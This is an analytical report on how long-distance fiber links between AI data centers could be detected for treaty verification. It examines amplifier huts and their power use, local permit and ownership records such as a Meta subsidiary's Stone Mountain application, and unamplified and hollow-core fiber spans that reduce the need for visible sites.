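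Xenos gives larger numbers for what Ciena considers a conventional hut, with four fiber pairs per rack and 16 per hut. At that rate, a 20 Pbit/s network between AI sites would need 22 huts at every amplifier site. This is roughly consistent with a rate of 51.2 Tbit/s per pair, at which 20 Pbit/s takes 391 pairs and fills 25 huts. Slightly faster transmitters would reduce the number to 22.

That example shouldn't be taken as typical of AI links. Xenos called it an "extreme" customer case in Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center fiber networks*, and Ciena sells the product that makes the 22 huts unnecessary. The figure of 16 pairs is also based on a small hut. Thomas told the Fiber Broadband Association that sites hold from 17 to 200 racks. If a 24-rack hut like Meta's had four pairs in every rack, it would amplify 96 pairs, and five such huts could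 handle the 20 Pbit/s. Some racks hold batteries and other equipment, though, so six or seven huts is more realistic.

The number of huts is a poor measure of capacity unless the observer knows how big they are and how much power they have.

### Multi-rail amplifiers

Equipment makers have responded to the power limit with the multi-rail amplifier, which handles many fiber pairs, or "rails," in one chassis. Each pair has its own amplification, but the pairs share the supporting equipment that a conventional design repeats for each one. For example, one instrument can check several fibers in turn because their power levels change slowly.

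The lasers that pump energy into the erbium also use less power now. Makers put several laser chips in one package and choose chips that tolerate heat, so the package needs no cooler of its own. Cignal AI's summary describes a component from the manufacturer Coherent that amplifies eight fibers in the space of one conventional amplifier, with a power draw that rises more slowly than the number of fibers.

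The three largest suppliers make similar claims. Cisco claims 75 percent less power and 80 percent less rack space per pair. Ciena also claims 75 percent less power, and fits 128 pairs into a rack that used to hold four. Nokia claims more than 60 percent less power, and its *When AI meets line systems* gives a density of four pairs per rack unit, or 160 per full rack.

These are manufacturers' figures, and the higher density is of little use unless a hut has enough power. Suppose a conventional pair draws 750 watts and a multi-rail pair draws a quarter of that, about 190 watts. A rack with 128 multi-rail pairs would then need 24 kW, six to twelve times what Meta now expects a rack to draw. An old 3 kW hut would run out of power after 16 pairs, with most of the rack still empty. Cignal AI's summary also gives 16 pairs in 3 kW, which is what Cisco's advertised saving would produce starting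 from four pairs.

According to the summary, Cisco is also working toward supporting 128 pairs within 12 kW, the budget for newly built huts. With the 75 percent saving claimed today, 12 kW would support 64 pairs, so reaching 128 would mean halving the power per pair to 94 watts. Cisco's announcement mentions neither 12 kW nor 3 kW, so the 128-pair figure is best read as a target.

One modern hut could now amplify all 391 fiber pairs in Ciena's 20 Pbit/s example. At 190 watts per pair, the amplifiers would draw about 73 kW, within the 48 to 96 kW that a modern 24-rack hut can supply to its equipment, and they would fit in four racks. Conventional amplifiers would draw about 290 kW for the same pairs, which would require several huts.

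Cignal AI reports that a large cloud company has placed a first purchase order for Ciena's multi-rail equipment, and that Nokia has a similar customer for its version. Ciena, Nokia and Cisco together make about 90 percent of optical transport sales to cloud providers, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro, quoted in *Fierce Network's Cisco debuts optical line system, pluggables to reduce power and footprint*. Ciena is making versions that fit both older and new huts.

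### Epoch AI's network, site by site

Epoch AI's hypothetical training run connects 23 data centers in a ring with 4,800 km of cable, so the links between neighbors average 209 km. A link of that length needs two amplifier sites along the way with spans of either 80 or 100 km, so the 23 links would need about 46.

The links would vary greatly in length. Epoch AI lists the coordinates of the gas plants beside the data centers it covers. A short ring of straight lines connecting these plants is about 3,800 km long, and adding 25% to each link for bends in the route gives the stated 4,800 km. With that allowance, the shortest link is less than 1 km, between two plants near Monroe, Georgia, and the longest is about 830 km, from central Illinois to northwest Georgia.

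Counting sites link by link gives about 40 with 100 km spans and about 50 with 80 km spans, so the average predicted the total fairly well but not where the sites would be. Eleven of the 23 links are shorter than 120 km and could run without any amplifier site, while the two longest would need 14 to 17 sites in total. Six of the data centers, in northern Illinois and southern Wisconsin, form an unbroken chain of short links, and the gas plants beside them have about 2.3 gigawatts of spare capacity. Those six could train a model together without any amplifier huts between them.

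The count of 46 amplifier sites for Epoch AI's network may be slightly low, judging by real routes. JSA's *LSC Supports AI Innovation With New Dark Fiber Route* describes a 500-mile (805 km) cable from St. Louis to Tulsa that Light Source Communications is building for a large cloud tenant. It has eight amplifier sites, which makes each span about 89 km. A project that Network Connex worked on for the fiber company Zayo has 16 sites on about 700 miles (1,127 km), or one span every 66 km if the cable is a single line. At that spacing, Epoch AI's network would need around 60 sites.

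Each link in the network carries 6 Pbit/s on about 120 fiber pairs. Nokia puts the typical connection between the regional data centers of the leading AI and cloud companies slightly higher, at 128 pairs or more. The number of huts depends almost entirely on the equipment:

| Hut and equipment | Pairs per hut | Huts per site | Huts at 46 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kW hut, conventional | 4–5 | 24–30 | 1,104–1,380 |
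| Ciena's conventional hut | 16 | 8 | 368 |
| 24-rack hut, conventional, 4 pairs per rack | 96 | 2 | 92 |
| 3 kW hut, multi-rail | 16 | 8 | 368 |
| New hut with one 128-pair rack | 128 | 1 | 46 |

Eight huts would be conspicuous because their roofs would cover about 640 square meters, more than two-thirds of an ordinary compound, which also needs room for generators and trucks. The 22 huts in Ciena's example would cover nearly twice the area of an ordinary compound.

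A group of four or five huts would be much weaker evidence. City of Lansing, Kansas' *De Soto ILA Shelter Site Plan and CUP* (2025) describes a 0.89-acre site with room for up to four structures, and nothing in it suggests that the builder is an AI company. San Diego County approved one fiber regeneration station on a rural site in 1998, behind an eight-foot fence with razor wire. It approved four more buildings there in 2001, at the height of the telecom boom and long before anyone needed to link AI sites.

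With multi-rail equipment, the difference in size disappears. The equipment for the 120 fiber pairs would draw about 23 kW, and the whole hut would draw 56 to 68 kW with ordinary cooling. A full, older 24-rack hut carrying telephone and internet traffic draws nearly as much. An amplifier site on a 6 Pbit/s training link would therefore resemble a decades-old one in both overhead imagery and electricity use.

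A developer that used low-communication training would need even less rack space. If it cut the traffic to one fiber pair, each site would need a quarter of one conventional rack, and an existing hut might well have room for that.

### What the huts cost

Epoch AI left amplifier sites out of its $410 million budget for the network. In a footnote, it estimated that they would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or $2.4 to $4.8 million altogether. Across 46 sites, that is $52,000 to $104,000 each, less than the price of an empty hut.

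*Costs at-a-Glance* (2017), a price list from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, draws on federally funded projects from 2009 to 2015. It lists a communications hut at $326,000 to $342,000, a generator at $70,000 to $182,000, and batteries and rectifiers at $20,000 to $35,000. Together these cost $416,000 to $559,000 per hut, excluding land, the grid connection and the amplifiers, at prices more than a decade old. Network Connex puts the cost of a small site today at around $1 million, with larger sites costing more.

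| Assumption | Total | Per km of route |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | $2.4–4.8 million | $500–1,000 |
| 46 huts at NTIA prices | $19–26 million | $4,000–5,400 |
| 46 huts at $1 million | $46 million | $9,600 |
| 368 huts at NTIA prices | $153–206 million | $32,000–43,000 |
| 368 huts at $1 million | $368 million | $77,000 |

The last row is too high, because eight huts on one site would share a fence, a road and a grid connection. But Epoch AI's estimate is too low by a factor of at least four with one hut per site and at least 30 with eight. With eight per site, the huts would cost about as much as digging the trench.

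Epoch AI's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Adding the full $368 million would bring the network's cost to $778 million, still less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost to build. A company that could afford the data centers would not give up on a long link because of the price of its huts. But using multi-rail amplifiers would save it more than $100 million on buildings, minus any extra cost of the amplifiers, so it would have good reason to build small, inconspicuous sites even if it had nothing to hide.

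## What permits and power connections reveal

In the United States, a company that wants to build an amplifier site usually needs permission from a county or city, and the request often appears on a public website. These filings can identify a hut that would be hard to recognize in a satellite image, and can do so months before construction begins. But the records are patchy and depend largely on each county's zoning rules.

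### An application near Atlanta

In June 2026, AECOM applied to DeKalb County, Georgia, on behalf of Middle Mile Infrastructure, to put amplifier huts on a vacant plot in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta. The 1.24-acre plot is mostly woodland and lies between a shopping center and single-family houses.

AECOM's reference for the project is "MMI ATL 1.98". The letters presumably stand for the company and Atlanta. The number looks like a position in a series, though AECOM doesn't explain it. AECOM describes the site as a critical part of a larger regional fiber network, but the application doesn't give the network's route or the locations of the neighboring sites.

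The company planned to start with two huts, two generators and a bare foundation for a third, and eventually to have no more than four huts. Each would be a prefabricated concrete building of the usual size (864 square feet) and 12.5 feet tall. Six air-conditioning units on the end walls of each hut would run day and night. AECOM calculated that four huts would break the county's noise rules, so it added an eight-foot masonry wall around them.

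The generators would burn natural gas from an extended main, so the site would have no diesel tank. A three-phase power line, the kind that supplies shops and small factories, already reached the corner of the plot, and AECOM didn't expect to need to modify it. The application contains no figure for the load, but the site could draw between 0.5 and 1.2 megawatts if each of the four huts held 24 racks of modern equipment, as in Meta's own design.

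Even the number of huts differs between documents in the county's file. AECOM's letter gives two, rising to four, while its ecological survey for the same project gives two. The county planners' report, DeKalb County's *Application of Christina Lewis for a Special Land Use Permit (SLUP)* (2026), gives three. An inspector who read only one of these documents could be wrong by a factor of two.

DeKalb's zoning code lists the uses it allows on each type of land, and fiber huts are not on the list. In March 2026, a county planner decided that the closest match was an "attached wireless communication facility", although the huts would serve buried cable. The code allows such a facility only as an addition to another use of the land. A stand-alone hut therefore needed a special land use permit, which involves public hearings.

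The category makes the application hard to find by keyword. The March form lists the land use as "Cell tower." The DeKalb County Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Minutes* (2026) lists the case under the name of the agent for AECOM's client, as a wireless facility at a street address. The minutes contain neither the word "fiber" nor the company's name, so an inspector searching for either would miss the case. The planners' report correctly describes the huts as equipment for a long-haul fiber network.

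Most of the public record exists because the huts fit the zoning code poorly. If the code had allowed fiber huts on commercial land, the company might have needed only a building permit. County staff suggested the company could avoid the hearings by combining its plot with the shopping center next door. The huts would then count as an addition to the shopping center and need no special permit.

| 2026 | What happened in DeKalb County |
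|---|---|
| March 12 | A planner signs the pre-application form |
| June 8 | Last day for the applicant to hold a meeting with residents |
| June 15 | AECOM dates its letter of application |
| August | A community council votes 5–3 against the huts |
| August 18 | County planners finish a report recommending approval |
| September 1 | The planning commission votes 4–3 to recommend denial |
| September 24 | Date set for the elected Board of Commissioners to hear the case |

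The first document predates the final hearing by more than six months, which is a long warning compared with the few days in which Meta hopes to put up its new flat-pack hut.

Residents also scrutinized the application, sending the planning department so many emails and petitions that it couldn't record every one. The community council thought the land was environmentally sensitive and the benefits too small for the risks. Data centers were already controversial in the county. Dukes (2026), in *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*, reported in July that the commissioners had extended a ban on new data center applications until September while they studied the effects on infrastructure. The hut application went ahead during the ban because the county was treating the hut as a wireless facility.

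### Who owns the applicant

AECOM's application doesn't mention Meta, but the company behind it, Middle Mile Infrastructure, appears to be a Meta subsidiary. Facebook's 2019 engineering post *Building backbone network infrastructure* introduced Middle Mile Infrastructure as the subsidiary that would sell spare capacity on Facebook's long-distance cables.

Selling capacity can make a company a telecommunications carrier, and carriers often need a certificate from a state regulator, which requires an application that discloses ownership. Middle Mile Infrastructure's *Application for the Certificate of Authority for Interexchange Service*, filed in South Dakota in 2021, describes the company as a wholly owned subsidiary and gives an address in Menlo Park, California. That November, its lawyers told the South Dakota regulator that the parent company had changed its name from Facebook to Meta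 Platforms (May Adam, *In the Matter of Application of Middle Mile Infrastructure, LLC*, 2021). The register of filings in Tennessee Public Utility Commission's *Docket 2100072* (2021) includes an April 2022 affidavit that Meta wholly owns the company.

The evidence for the connection to Georgia is a matching company name. It is strong evidence because the name is distinctive and the business is the same, but a Georgia ownership filing would confirm or rule out the connection.

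Meta owns the Stone Mountain huts, though an inspector going by location alone might have taken them for part of Microsoft's AI network, which runs from Atlanta to Wisconsin. But Meta's ownership doesn't show what the huts are for. In 2019, Facebook was planning cables to join its data centers in Ohio, Virginia and North Carolina, and it had already built a 200-mile cable between its sites in New Mexico and Texas. It planned to keep part of the capacity on the new routes and sell the rest to other network operators. The Stone Mountain site could carry AI training traffic, ordinary Facebook traffic, other companies' traffic or all three.

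### The records a site can leave

Zoning files are the most informative public source, but a site can leave several other records. The table lists them in roughly the order they appear in the United States.

| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier certificate | State utility regulator | Often years before a given site | Parent company |
| Land purchase or lease | County deed office, although a lease may stay private | Before construction, sometimes only after zoning approval | Location, and the legal name of the buyer or tenant |
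| Zoning application | County or city planning department | Months before construction | Number and size of huts, cooling, generators |
| Public hearing | Planning board or elected commissioners | Months before construction | Objections, conditions, votes |
| Building permit | County or city building department | Shortly before construction | Detailed plans |
| Electricity service request | The local utility | Before the site starts operating | Power needed |
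| Generator permit, if required | State or local air-quality agency | Before the generator runs | Engine size and fuel |

Land records may lag behind the zoning file. While DeKalb's planners were considering the huts, they listed a private individual as the owner of the Stone Mountain plot, so a deed search for Middle Mile Infrastructure would probably have found nothing there. A buyer has good reason to wait for the permit, since the plot is of little use without one. Elsewhere, the fiber company rents part of someone else's land and never buys any.

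Building permits come later and are more detailed. Bonner County, Idaho, requires a building location permit, along with a stormwater plan, before anyone disturbs the ground at its hut site. Where zoning rules don't require a hearing, the permit may be the only local warning, and a prefabricated hut could follow soon afterward.

An inspector would learn more about capacity from the electricity request than from any other record, because power limits how many fiber pairs a hut can amplify. It is also the hardest record to get, since utilities generally treat a customer's load as private. Zoning drawings give some idea of the power connection. The plans for Bonner County's newest hut include a new transformer and new utility poles, while a San Diego County plan shows a new underground supply, with the details to be worked out with the utility. At Stone Mountain, where the existing line was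 expected to be enough, the connection might involve almost no visible work.

Even if an inspector knew exactly how much power a hut had for its equipment, they would have to find out which kind of amplifier was inside to estimate how many fiber pairs it could amplify. A hut with 48 kW could amplify about 64 pairs at 750 watts each, or about 250 with multi-rail amplifiers at 190 watts each.

Under Bonner County Planning Department's *File CUP0020-23* (2024), a backup generator at the Idaho site needs no air-quality permit if it runs for less than 225 hours a month, which is nearly a third of the time. A generator that runs only during power cuts and monthly tests would normally stay far below that limit, so it would leave no air-quality permit to find. AECOM expects tests at Stone Mountain to last 5 to 15 minutes each, or one to three hours a year in total. The Idaho operator must record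 running hours monthly, keep the records for two years and show them to officials on request. Those records would show when the site lost power, but not its data traffic.

### One kind of building, four descriptions

Officials in other counties have approved similar huts under different names, so an inspector who knew DeKalb's terms would have to learn new ones for each county.

| County | Description of the site | Who applied | Huts |
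|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb, Georgia | Attached wireless communication facility | An agent for Middle Mile Infrastructure | Up to four of 864 sq ft |
| Bonner, Idaho | Fiber optic relay facility, under the rules for public utilities | The landowner | One of 384 sq ft, then a second |
| San Diego, California | Fiber optic cable regeneration station, classed as a minor utility | A design company | A new one of 846 sq ft on an existing site |
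| Harris, Georgia | Fiber-optic utility shelter | Two individuals | A shelter on a one-acre site |

In Bonner County, a hearing examiner approved the first hut in April 2024, on a rented area of 36 by 75 feet beside a highway. The decision letter went to the landowner and names only one fiber company, Intermountain Infrastructure Group, whose representative is listed at the end as receiving a copy. The county's findings and conditions also refer to federal rules on radio emissions, perhaps because its officials were used to dealing with antennas.

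Bonner County Planning Department's *File MOD0009-25* (2026) records the unanimous approval, in March 2026, of a second, identical hut at the site, with its own diesel generator and fenced compound. The plan gives coordinates for all four corners of the new 75-by-90-foot rented area. The decision letter names no fiber company, so an inspector would have to go back to the 2024 file to find one.

Intermountain Infrastructure Group (IIG) has announced a long route across the northern United States on which it owns the cable, conduit and amplifier sites. It says the demand comes from cloud providers, AI infrastructure operators and others, and it has several customers it does not name. The Bonner County hut could be on that route, since the route could plausibly cross Idaho's northern panhandle, but neither the permits nor the announcement confirms that it is.

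San Diego County's file is easier to find in a search because the case is named after the fiber company, as "Zayo Pine Valley 2023". In County of San Diego's *Zoning Administrator Hearing Report* (2025), planners recommend approving a new 846-square-foot hut and generator on the rural site that the county has licensed for fiber equipment since 1998. The applicant is Five Nine Design Group, and the drawings name Zayo as the owner. The file contains coordinates, a plan of the buried fiber and the power supply, and a history of earlier changes, including two hydrogen fuel cells in 2019.

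A local planning group backed that project in January 2024, 15 months before the April 2025 hearing. The county wrote to about 20 neighbors when the company applied and to 22 people before the hearing, and received no comments. It considered the addition too small to need a full environmental review. The second Bonner County hut also passed without a dissenting vote. Only DeKalb's proposal, on a new site next to houses, met organized opposition, so a developer who wanted to avoid attention would do better to add a hut to an existing hut site.

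A hut's cooling equipment may hint at what is inside. The San Diego hut is almost the same size as those planned for Stone Mountain, but the county's report lists two wall-mounted air conditioners for it, while AECOM lists six for each Stone Mountain hut. The Stone Mountain huts may hold equipment that draws much more power. The difference could equally be due to smaller units, more spares or the climate, so an inspector would need the units' ratings before drawing any conclusion.

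The Harris County case shows how a name can link sites that have no other visible connection. In May 2026, county commissioners unanimously approved a shelter for boosting fiber signals, according to Citizen Portal's *Board approves special‑use permit for fiber‑optic booster* (2026), an AI-written meeting summary that carries a warning about possible mistakes. One of the two applicants was Rex Atkinson, and the same name appears on the San Diego drawings as project manager for Five Nine, which Zayo lists as a contractor on another of its routes.

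This suggests that the Harris County shelter is for Zayo, but the summary doesn't name the owner, and a design company can have many clients. An inspector could use such evidence to decide which files to request next, but relying on it for anything more would be rash.

### Numbered sites in a federal grant report

Public funding creates another kind of record. Zayo is building a 649-mile (1,045 km) cable from Dallas to El Paso with a federal grant meant to improve internet access in rural Texas. The government is due to pay $55 million of the $92 million cost, and in return Zayo must report its progress twice a year.

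These reports number the amplifier sites. Zayo reports in its *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2025) that construction began near site 8 in April 2025 and that some contract terms for site 3 were still not agreed. The formula for long routes gives a minimum of 10 to 13 sites for a cable of this length. The numbering therefore helps an inspector estimate how many sites are missing from a list, which no single county file can do.

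Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) covers the following six months. Crews placed the huts at sites 1, 2 and 3 in early March 2026. By the end of March, Zayo had completed 72% of the site preparation and 29% of the network, and had installed none of the electronic equipment. It reported delays in getting power to the amplifier sites but didn't expect them to hold up the project.

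On this route, at least, huts were standing months before they could carry any data. An inspector who spotted them promptly would have had time to ask questions before the link went live. The grant reports come too late to help much. Zayo's report on the March work is dated June 5, and its report on the April 2025 start is dated December 31, more than eight months later. County zoning files come out in advance, but an inspector has to know which county to check.

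A private link between AI sites would produce no report like this, because no subsidy would require one. The grant reports are more useful for testing a search method. An inspector could look for the Texas huts in county files and satellite images, then compare the results with Zayo's numbered sites to learn how many the search had missed.

### What officials don't ask

None of these records lists the customers at a site, the capacity of the link or the traffic on it. A zoning board decides whether a building suits its surroundings, so it asks about noise, trees, drainage and truck visits and has no reason to ask who will rent the fiber.

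AECOM describes the users at Stone Mountain only as "private and public network providers at local and regional scales", a vague description that the rules allow. In Harris County, commissioners asked who might benefit, but they meant local households. The applicants replied that the shelter would make internet service possible, but that a retail provider would still have to offer it.

The federal form is a little more informative because it includes the number of agreements Zayo has signed with other network providers, though not their names. At the end of September 2025, the number was zero. Zayo also promises "dedicated fibers" for the rural network, which suggests that other strands in the same cable will be available for other business. A company could lease some of those strands to connect two AI sites after the grant reports had ended, and the project's public description would still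 be about rural broadband.

Permits can still narrow the possibilities. They give a location and a date, usually include the size of the buildings, and may lead to an owner with some work. Any other information would have to come from the owner or its tenants.

### Outside the United States

A treaty couldn't rely on American county websites alone, because it would have to work in other countries too. In Europe, many huts may never have a detailed permit file. EXA Infrastructure, which operates more than 300 amplifier sites there, describes its standard steel cabins in a blog post, *Behind the Scenes of Europe’s Digital Infrastructure* (2025). It can install them quickly, "usually without complex building permits", and make them blend into their surroundings. EXA still has to secure land, permits and power for its routes, so some paperwork presumably exists, but the post doesn't cover how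 much of it the public can read in each country.

EXA also plans to power more of its southern European sites with solar and cool them with outside air. Those sites would draw less from the grid and need less mechanical cooling, which would weaken two of the clues that American files provide.

The American and European evidence is no guide to China or the Gulf states, or to cases where governments waive permits or keep them secret for national security. It is not yet known whether offices in China or the Gulf states keep comparable files on huts, or whether a foreign inspector could read them. Even in the United States, local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government, so a hut on a military base could go up without a county hearing or any of the documents that made the Stone Mountain site so easy to study.

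## How far a link can run without an amplifier site

Builders don't have to apply for an amplifier site if the link can run without one. Ordinary transceivers, with amplifiers only in the data centers at each end, reach about 120 km. To go further without a site, engineers can send extra power into the fiber from its ends or use fiber that loses less light. Sending extra power is an established technique, but the fiber loses most of its capacity. Lower-loss fiber is newer. In June 2026 three Chinese companies used it to send a normal fiber pair's worth of data 206.5 km with no equipment in between.

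### Amplifying the light from the ends

Raman amplification uses the transmission fiber itself as the amplifier, so the operator installs nothing along the route. A strong pump laser at one end sends light down the same fiber as the data, at a wavelength about 100 nanometers shorter. When a pump photon meets a data photon, the glass can take up part of the pump photon's energy as vibration and release the rest as a copy of the data photon.

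Where the signal is amplified matters more than by how much. A pump laser at the receiving end, shining back toward the transmitter, strengthens the signal over the last few tens of kilometers, before it has faded to its weakest. An ordinary amplifier inside the data center receives fainter light, so the noise it adds is larger relative to the signal. In *One Hop Beyond*, Pelouch and Frame estimate that a modest Raman module improves the signal by about 4.5 dB on a long land span, which is worth roughly 22 km of ordinary fiber. Both work for Xtera, which sells such modules.

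Stronger pumping helps up to a gain of about 25 dB. Past that point, light that scatters backward in the glass gains so much power that some of it scatters forward again and arrives as an echo. Newer fiber with a wider core loses less light and tolerates a stronger signal, but it also spreads out the pump light, which reduces a gain of 25 dB to less than 18 dB.

Pump light that survives the first 100 km or so can also power an amplifier partway along the cable. Engineers splice in a short coil of erbium fiber at that point, and the leftover light excites the erbium just as a pump laser in a hut would. This remotely pumped amplifier needs no electricity on site and fits in a sealed joint underground or on the seabed, so an inspector would find no building, fence or power line above it.

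### A 350 km span and the capacity it gives up

Kaminski, Sutili and colleagues (2021), in *All-Optical Nonlinear Pre-Compensation of Long-Reach Unrepeatered Systems*, simulated a 350 km span that uses all of these tools. It starts with 100 km of wide-core fiber, where the signal is strongest, followed by 250 km of low-loss fiber. Raman pumps at both ends supply up to 200 milliwatts each, and a remotely pumped amplifier with 10 dB of gain sits 100 km before the receiver. Even at 0.16 dB/km, a good figure for undersea fiber, a 350 km span loses 56 dB, so without amplification only about one photon in 400,000 would arrive.

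The simulated span has seven wavelengths, each sending 32 billion symbols per second. A similar 350 km link in the laboratory reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.7 dB. At that ratio, Shannon's formula allows at most 255 Gbit/s per wavelength, or 1.8 Tbit/s for all seven, about 3.5% of the 51.2 Tbit/s on a modern amplified pair. The simulation also tested a device that distorts the signal in advance to partly cancel the fiber's distortion. The device gained 2.6 dB, which would raise the limit to about 2.2 Tbit/s. More wavelengths are physically possible, but each added one would compete for the same pump light.

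At 1.8 Tbit/s per pair, Epoch AI's 6 Pbit/s link would need about 3,400 fiber pairs, which rules it out. Low-communication training of a 72-trillion-parameter model might need only 12 to 30 Tbit/s, which would fit on 7 to 17 pairs, well within one cable. If the method works at that model size, two sites 350 km apart could train together with no amplifier hut between them.

Kaminski and colleagues cite a longer span from a 2017 experiment, which sent 400 Gbit/s on each wavelength over 403 km. Pelouch and Frame say receivers can pick up data from more than 500 km away. But the number of wavelengths and the data rate of each fall steeply with distance. Pelouch and Frame estimate that beyond 400 to 450 km under the sea, a cable with powered amplifiers usually costs less per bit.

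Operators use these long spans where a powered site would be difficult or expensive. Sea links of roughly 200 to 500 km often have no powered equipment under water. On land, the phone company TIM Brasil uses Raman pumping and remotely pumped amplifiers on several very long spans over the Amazon jungle, part of a 2,000 km network built on a power grid.

Long spans without an amplifier are rare on land because a single one can degrade a whole route. A span with 10 dB more loss than its neighbors, equal to about 50 km of extra fiber, adds as much noise as ten of those neighbors. An amplifier hut removes the problem for around $1 million. Few operators would accept the lost capacity where they could buy an acre and connect it to the grid, but a developer hiding a link might.

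### Fiber with an air core

Hollow-core fiber carries light through an air core 20 to 35 micrometers wide, surrounded by a ring of glass tubes with walls about half a micrometer thick. The walls reflect light back into the core, except at certain wavelengths that resonate inside the glass and leak out. Manufacturers make the walls thin enough that the longest of these wavelengths is well below the band around 1,550 nanometers that carries the data. Smaller tubes nested inside the larger ones return most of the light that still escapes.

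The loss in glass fiber can't fall much further because the glass itself scatters light. Physics World's *New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission* (2025) puts the loss of the best glass fiber at about 0.14 dB/km. Hollow-core fiber avoids most of that scattering, and its remaining losses come from leakage, rough tube walls and tiny bends.

Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, report that the record loss fell from 0.65 dB/km in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and 0.091 in 2025, the last measured over 15 km of fiber. They warn that such records come from individual fibers, often short ones, and that two ways of measuring loss can disagree by tens of percent. In 2026, the Chinese manufacturer YOFC reported a new record of 0.040 dB/km.

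The air core also removes most of the limit on launch power. In glass, strong light distorts its own signal and neighboring channels, so a fully loaded fiber works best with less than a tenth of a watt. In a hollow-core fiber, well under 1% of the light touches glass, and the distortion is at least about a thousand times weaker. Experimenters now launch 30 to 34.5 dBm (1 to 2.8 watts). At a loss of 0.1 dB/km, ten times the power adds 100 km of reach, twice what it would add in ordinary fiber even if the glass could tolerate the extra power.

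Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 152 km each of glass and hollow-core fiber in *Hollow-Core Fiber for Long-Span Optical Frequency Transfer*, using a very pure laser of the type that links atomic clocks. The glass fiber began to scatter light back toward the source at a power of a few dBm. The hollow-core fiber showed no such effect at 34 dBm, the most their equipment could supply. The difference is smaller for data signals, which spread over a wider range of wavelengths and so trigger less of this backward light.

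The short pieces of ordinary glass fiber that connect a hollow-core line to its amplifiers become a new bottleneck. In the model in *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic*, the best launch power is 12.3 dBm per wavelength, compared with 2.5 dBm for a glass line, and nearly all the remaining distortion arises in those short pieces.

### What the lower loss is worth in kilometers

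A 20 dB loss budget covers 100 km of ordinary glass fiber, or 220 km of hollow-core fiber with a loss of 0.091 dB/km. Joints use up part of the budget. The spot of light is about twice as wide in hollow-core fiber as in glass, so each joint between the two needs an adapter. Saber and colleagues allow 2 dB per span for splices and adapters in hollow-core fiber, and 0.5 dB in glass. The last column of the table subtracts those amounts.

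| Fiber | Loss per km | 20 dB covers | After joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glass | 0.20 dB | 100 km | 98 km |
| Best glass | 0.14 dB | 143 km | 139 km |
| Hollow-core, production, worse end | 0.15 dB | 133 km | 120 km |
| Hollow-core, production, better end | 0.10 dB | 200 km | 180 km |
| Hollow-core, 2025 result | 0.091 dB | 220 km | 198 km |
| Hollow-core, 2026 record | 0.040 dB | 500 km | 450 km |

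The production figures come from *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026). Loss in finished links varies even more than the table suggests. The 152 km link that Zhou and colleagues used averaged 0.18 dB/km including splices and connectors, which is barely better than ordinary glass fiber. YOFC has spliced together 266 km at 0.10 dB/km, including splices.

### The experiments

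| Year | Span between amplifiers | Total distance | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 120 km | 1,439 km | 25.6 Tbit/s |
| 2025 | up to 301.7 km | one span | far below 51 Tbit/s |
| 2026 | 206.5 km | one span | 51.3 Tbit/s |
| 2026 | 222 km, part hollow-core and part glass | 1,113 km | over 800 Gbit/s, probably per wavelength |
| 2026 | 266 km | 6,660 km | 21.7 Tbit/s |

The 206.5 km result matters most for links between AI sites because it did not sacrifice capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles*, YOFC ran the trial with the carrier China Telecom and the equipment maker Dekoli. They used only erbium amplifiers at the ends, the most powerful of which put out 33.5 dBm (2.2 watts). TechSpot adds that the trial used a live commercial cable, the longest hollow-core cable to cross a border.

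The signal-to-noise formula for amplified links makes the result less surprising. For 206.5 km of ordinary glass fiber with 0 dBm per wavelength, it gives a ratio of about 12 dB, too low for any standard 400 or 800 Gbit/s module. Spreading 33.5 dBm over 43 wavelengths gives each about 17 dBm, and hollow-core fiber at 0.15 dB/km would lose 31 dB over the same distance. With those values, the formula gives 39 dB, a ratio about 500 times higher.

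A normal glass route of that length would have two amplifier sites. The average link in Epoch AI's 23-site network is 209 km, almost exactly the length of the trial. But Tom's Hardware doesn't give the distance between the two ends of the cable, and field trials often join several strands of one cable to make a longer path. The ends may have been closer together than the trial length suggests, but the result still shows what the fiber can do.

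Results over longer distances come mostly from laboratories. In *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber* (Hong, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team sent light repeatedly around a three-span loop of about 360 km. Four trips covered 1,439 km at 25.6 Tbit/s, and eight covered 2,878 km at 20.6 Tbit/s. The rate was 10.3 Tbit/s past 6,000 km, and the longest run reached 11,154 km.

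*Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (Sohanpal, Sillekens and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 301.7 km span and the 222 km hybrid. A hybrid span needs less of the expensive hollow-core fiber because most of the benefit comes near the transmitter, where the light is brightest, and glass can carry it the rest of the way. One modeling study that Saber and Jiang review in *Beyond Silica Assumptions* found that glass could replace 25 to 50% of the hollow-core fiber with little loss of performance on city links and single long spans. An operator with glass already in the ground might therefore need to replace only part of a route.

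The 266 km experiment simulated an ocean crossing with fewer than 30 amplifier stations, compared with about 100 on a conventional cable. On a 1,100 km land route, spans of 222 or 266 km would need four amplifier sites, compared with 10 to 13 with conventional glass fiber. Saber and Jiang wrote in the same review that nobody had yet demonstrated these results in working networks. The 206.5 km trial has since provided some evidence for a single span, but none for a chain of spans.

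### Gas, stray light and repairs

The air in hollow-core fiber contains carbon dioxide, which absorbs light at certain wavelengths. The strongest absorption lines add up to 0.5 dB/km of loss and fall mostly in the L band, which carries about half the wavelengths on a modern fiber pair. Each line is only about 1 GHz wide, so it cuts a notch into a signal tens of gigahertz wide. In Saber and colleagues' model, the worst channel loses an extra 0.054 dB/km on average, or 11 dB over 200 km. Amplifiers can restore the channel's power but can't recover the part of the signal lost in the notch. The YOFC team worked around the lines by adjusting the rate and power of each wavelength. Manufacturers can also flush the fiber with another gas and seal it, which takes time.

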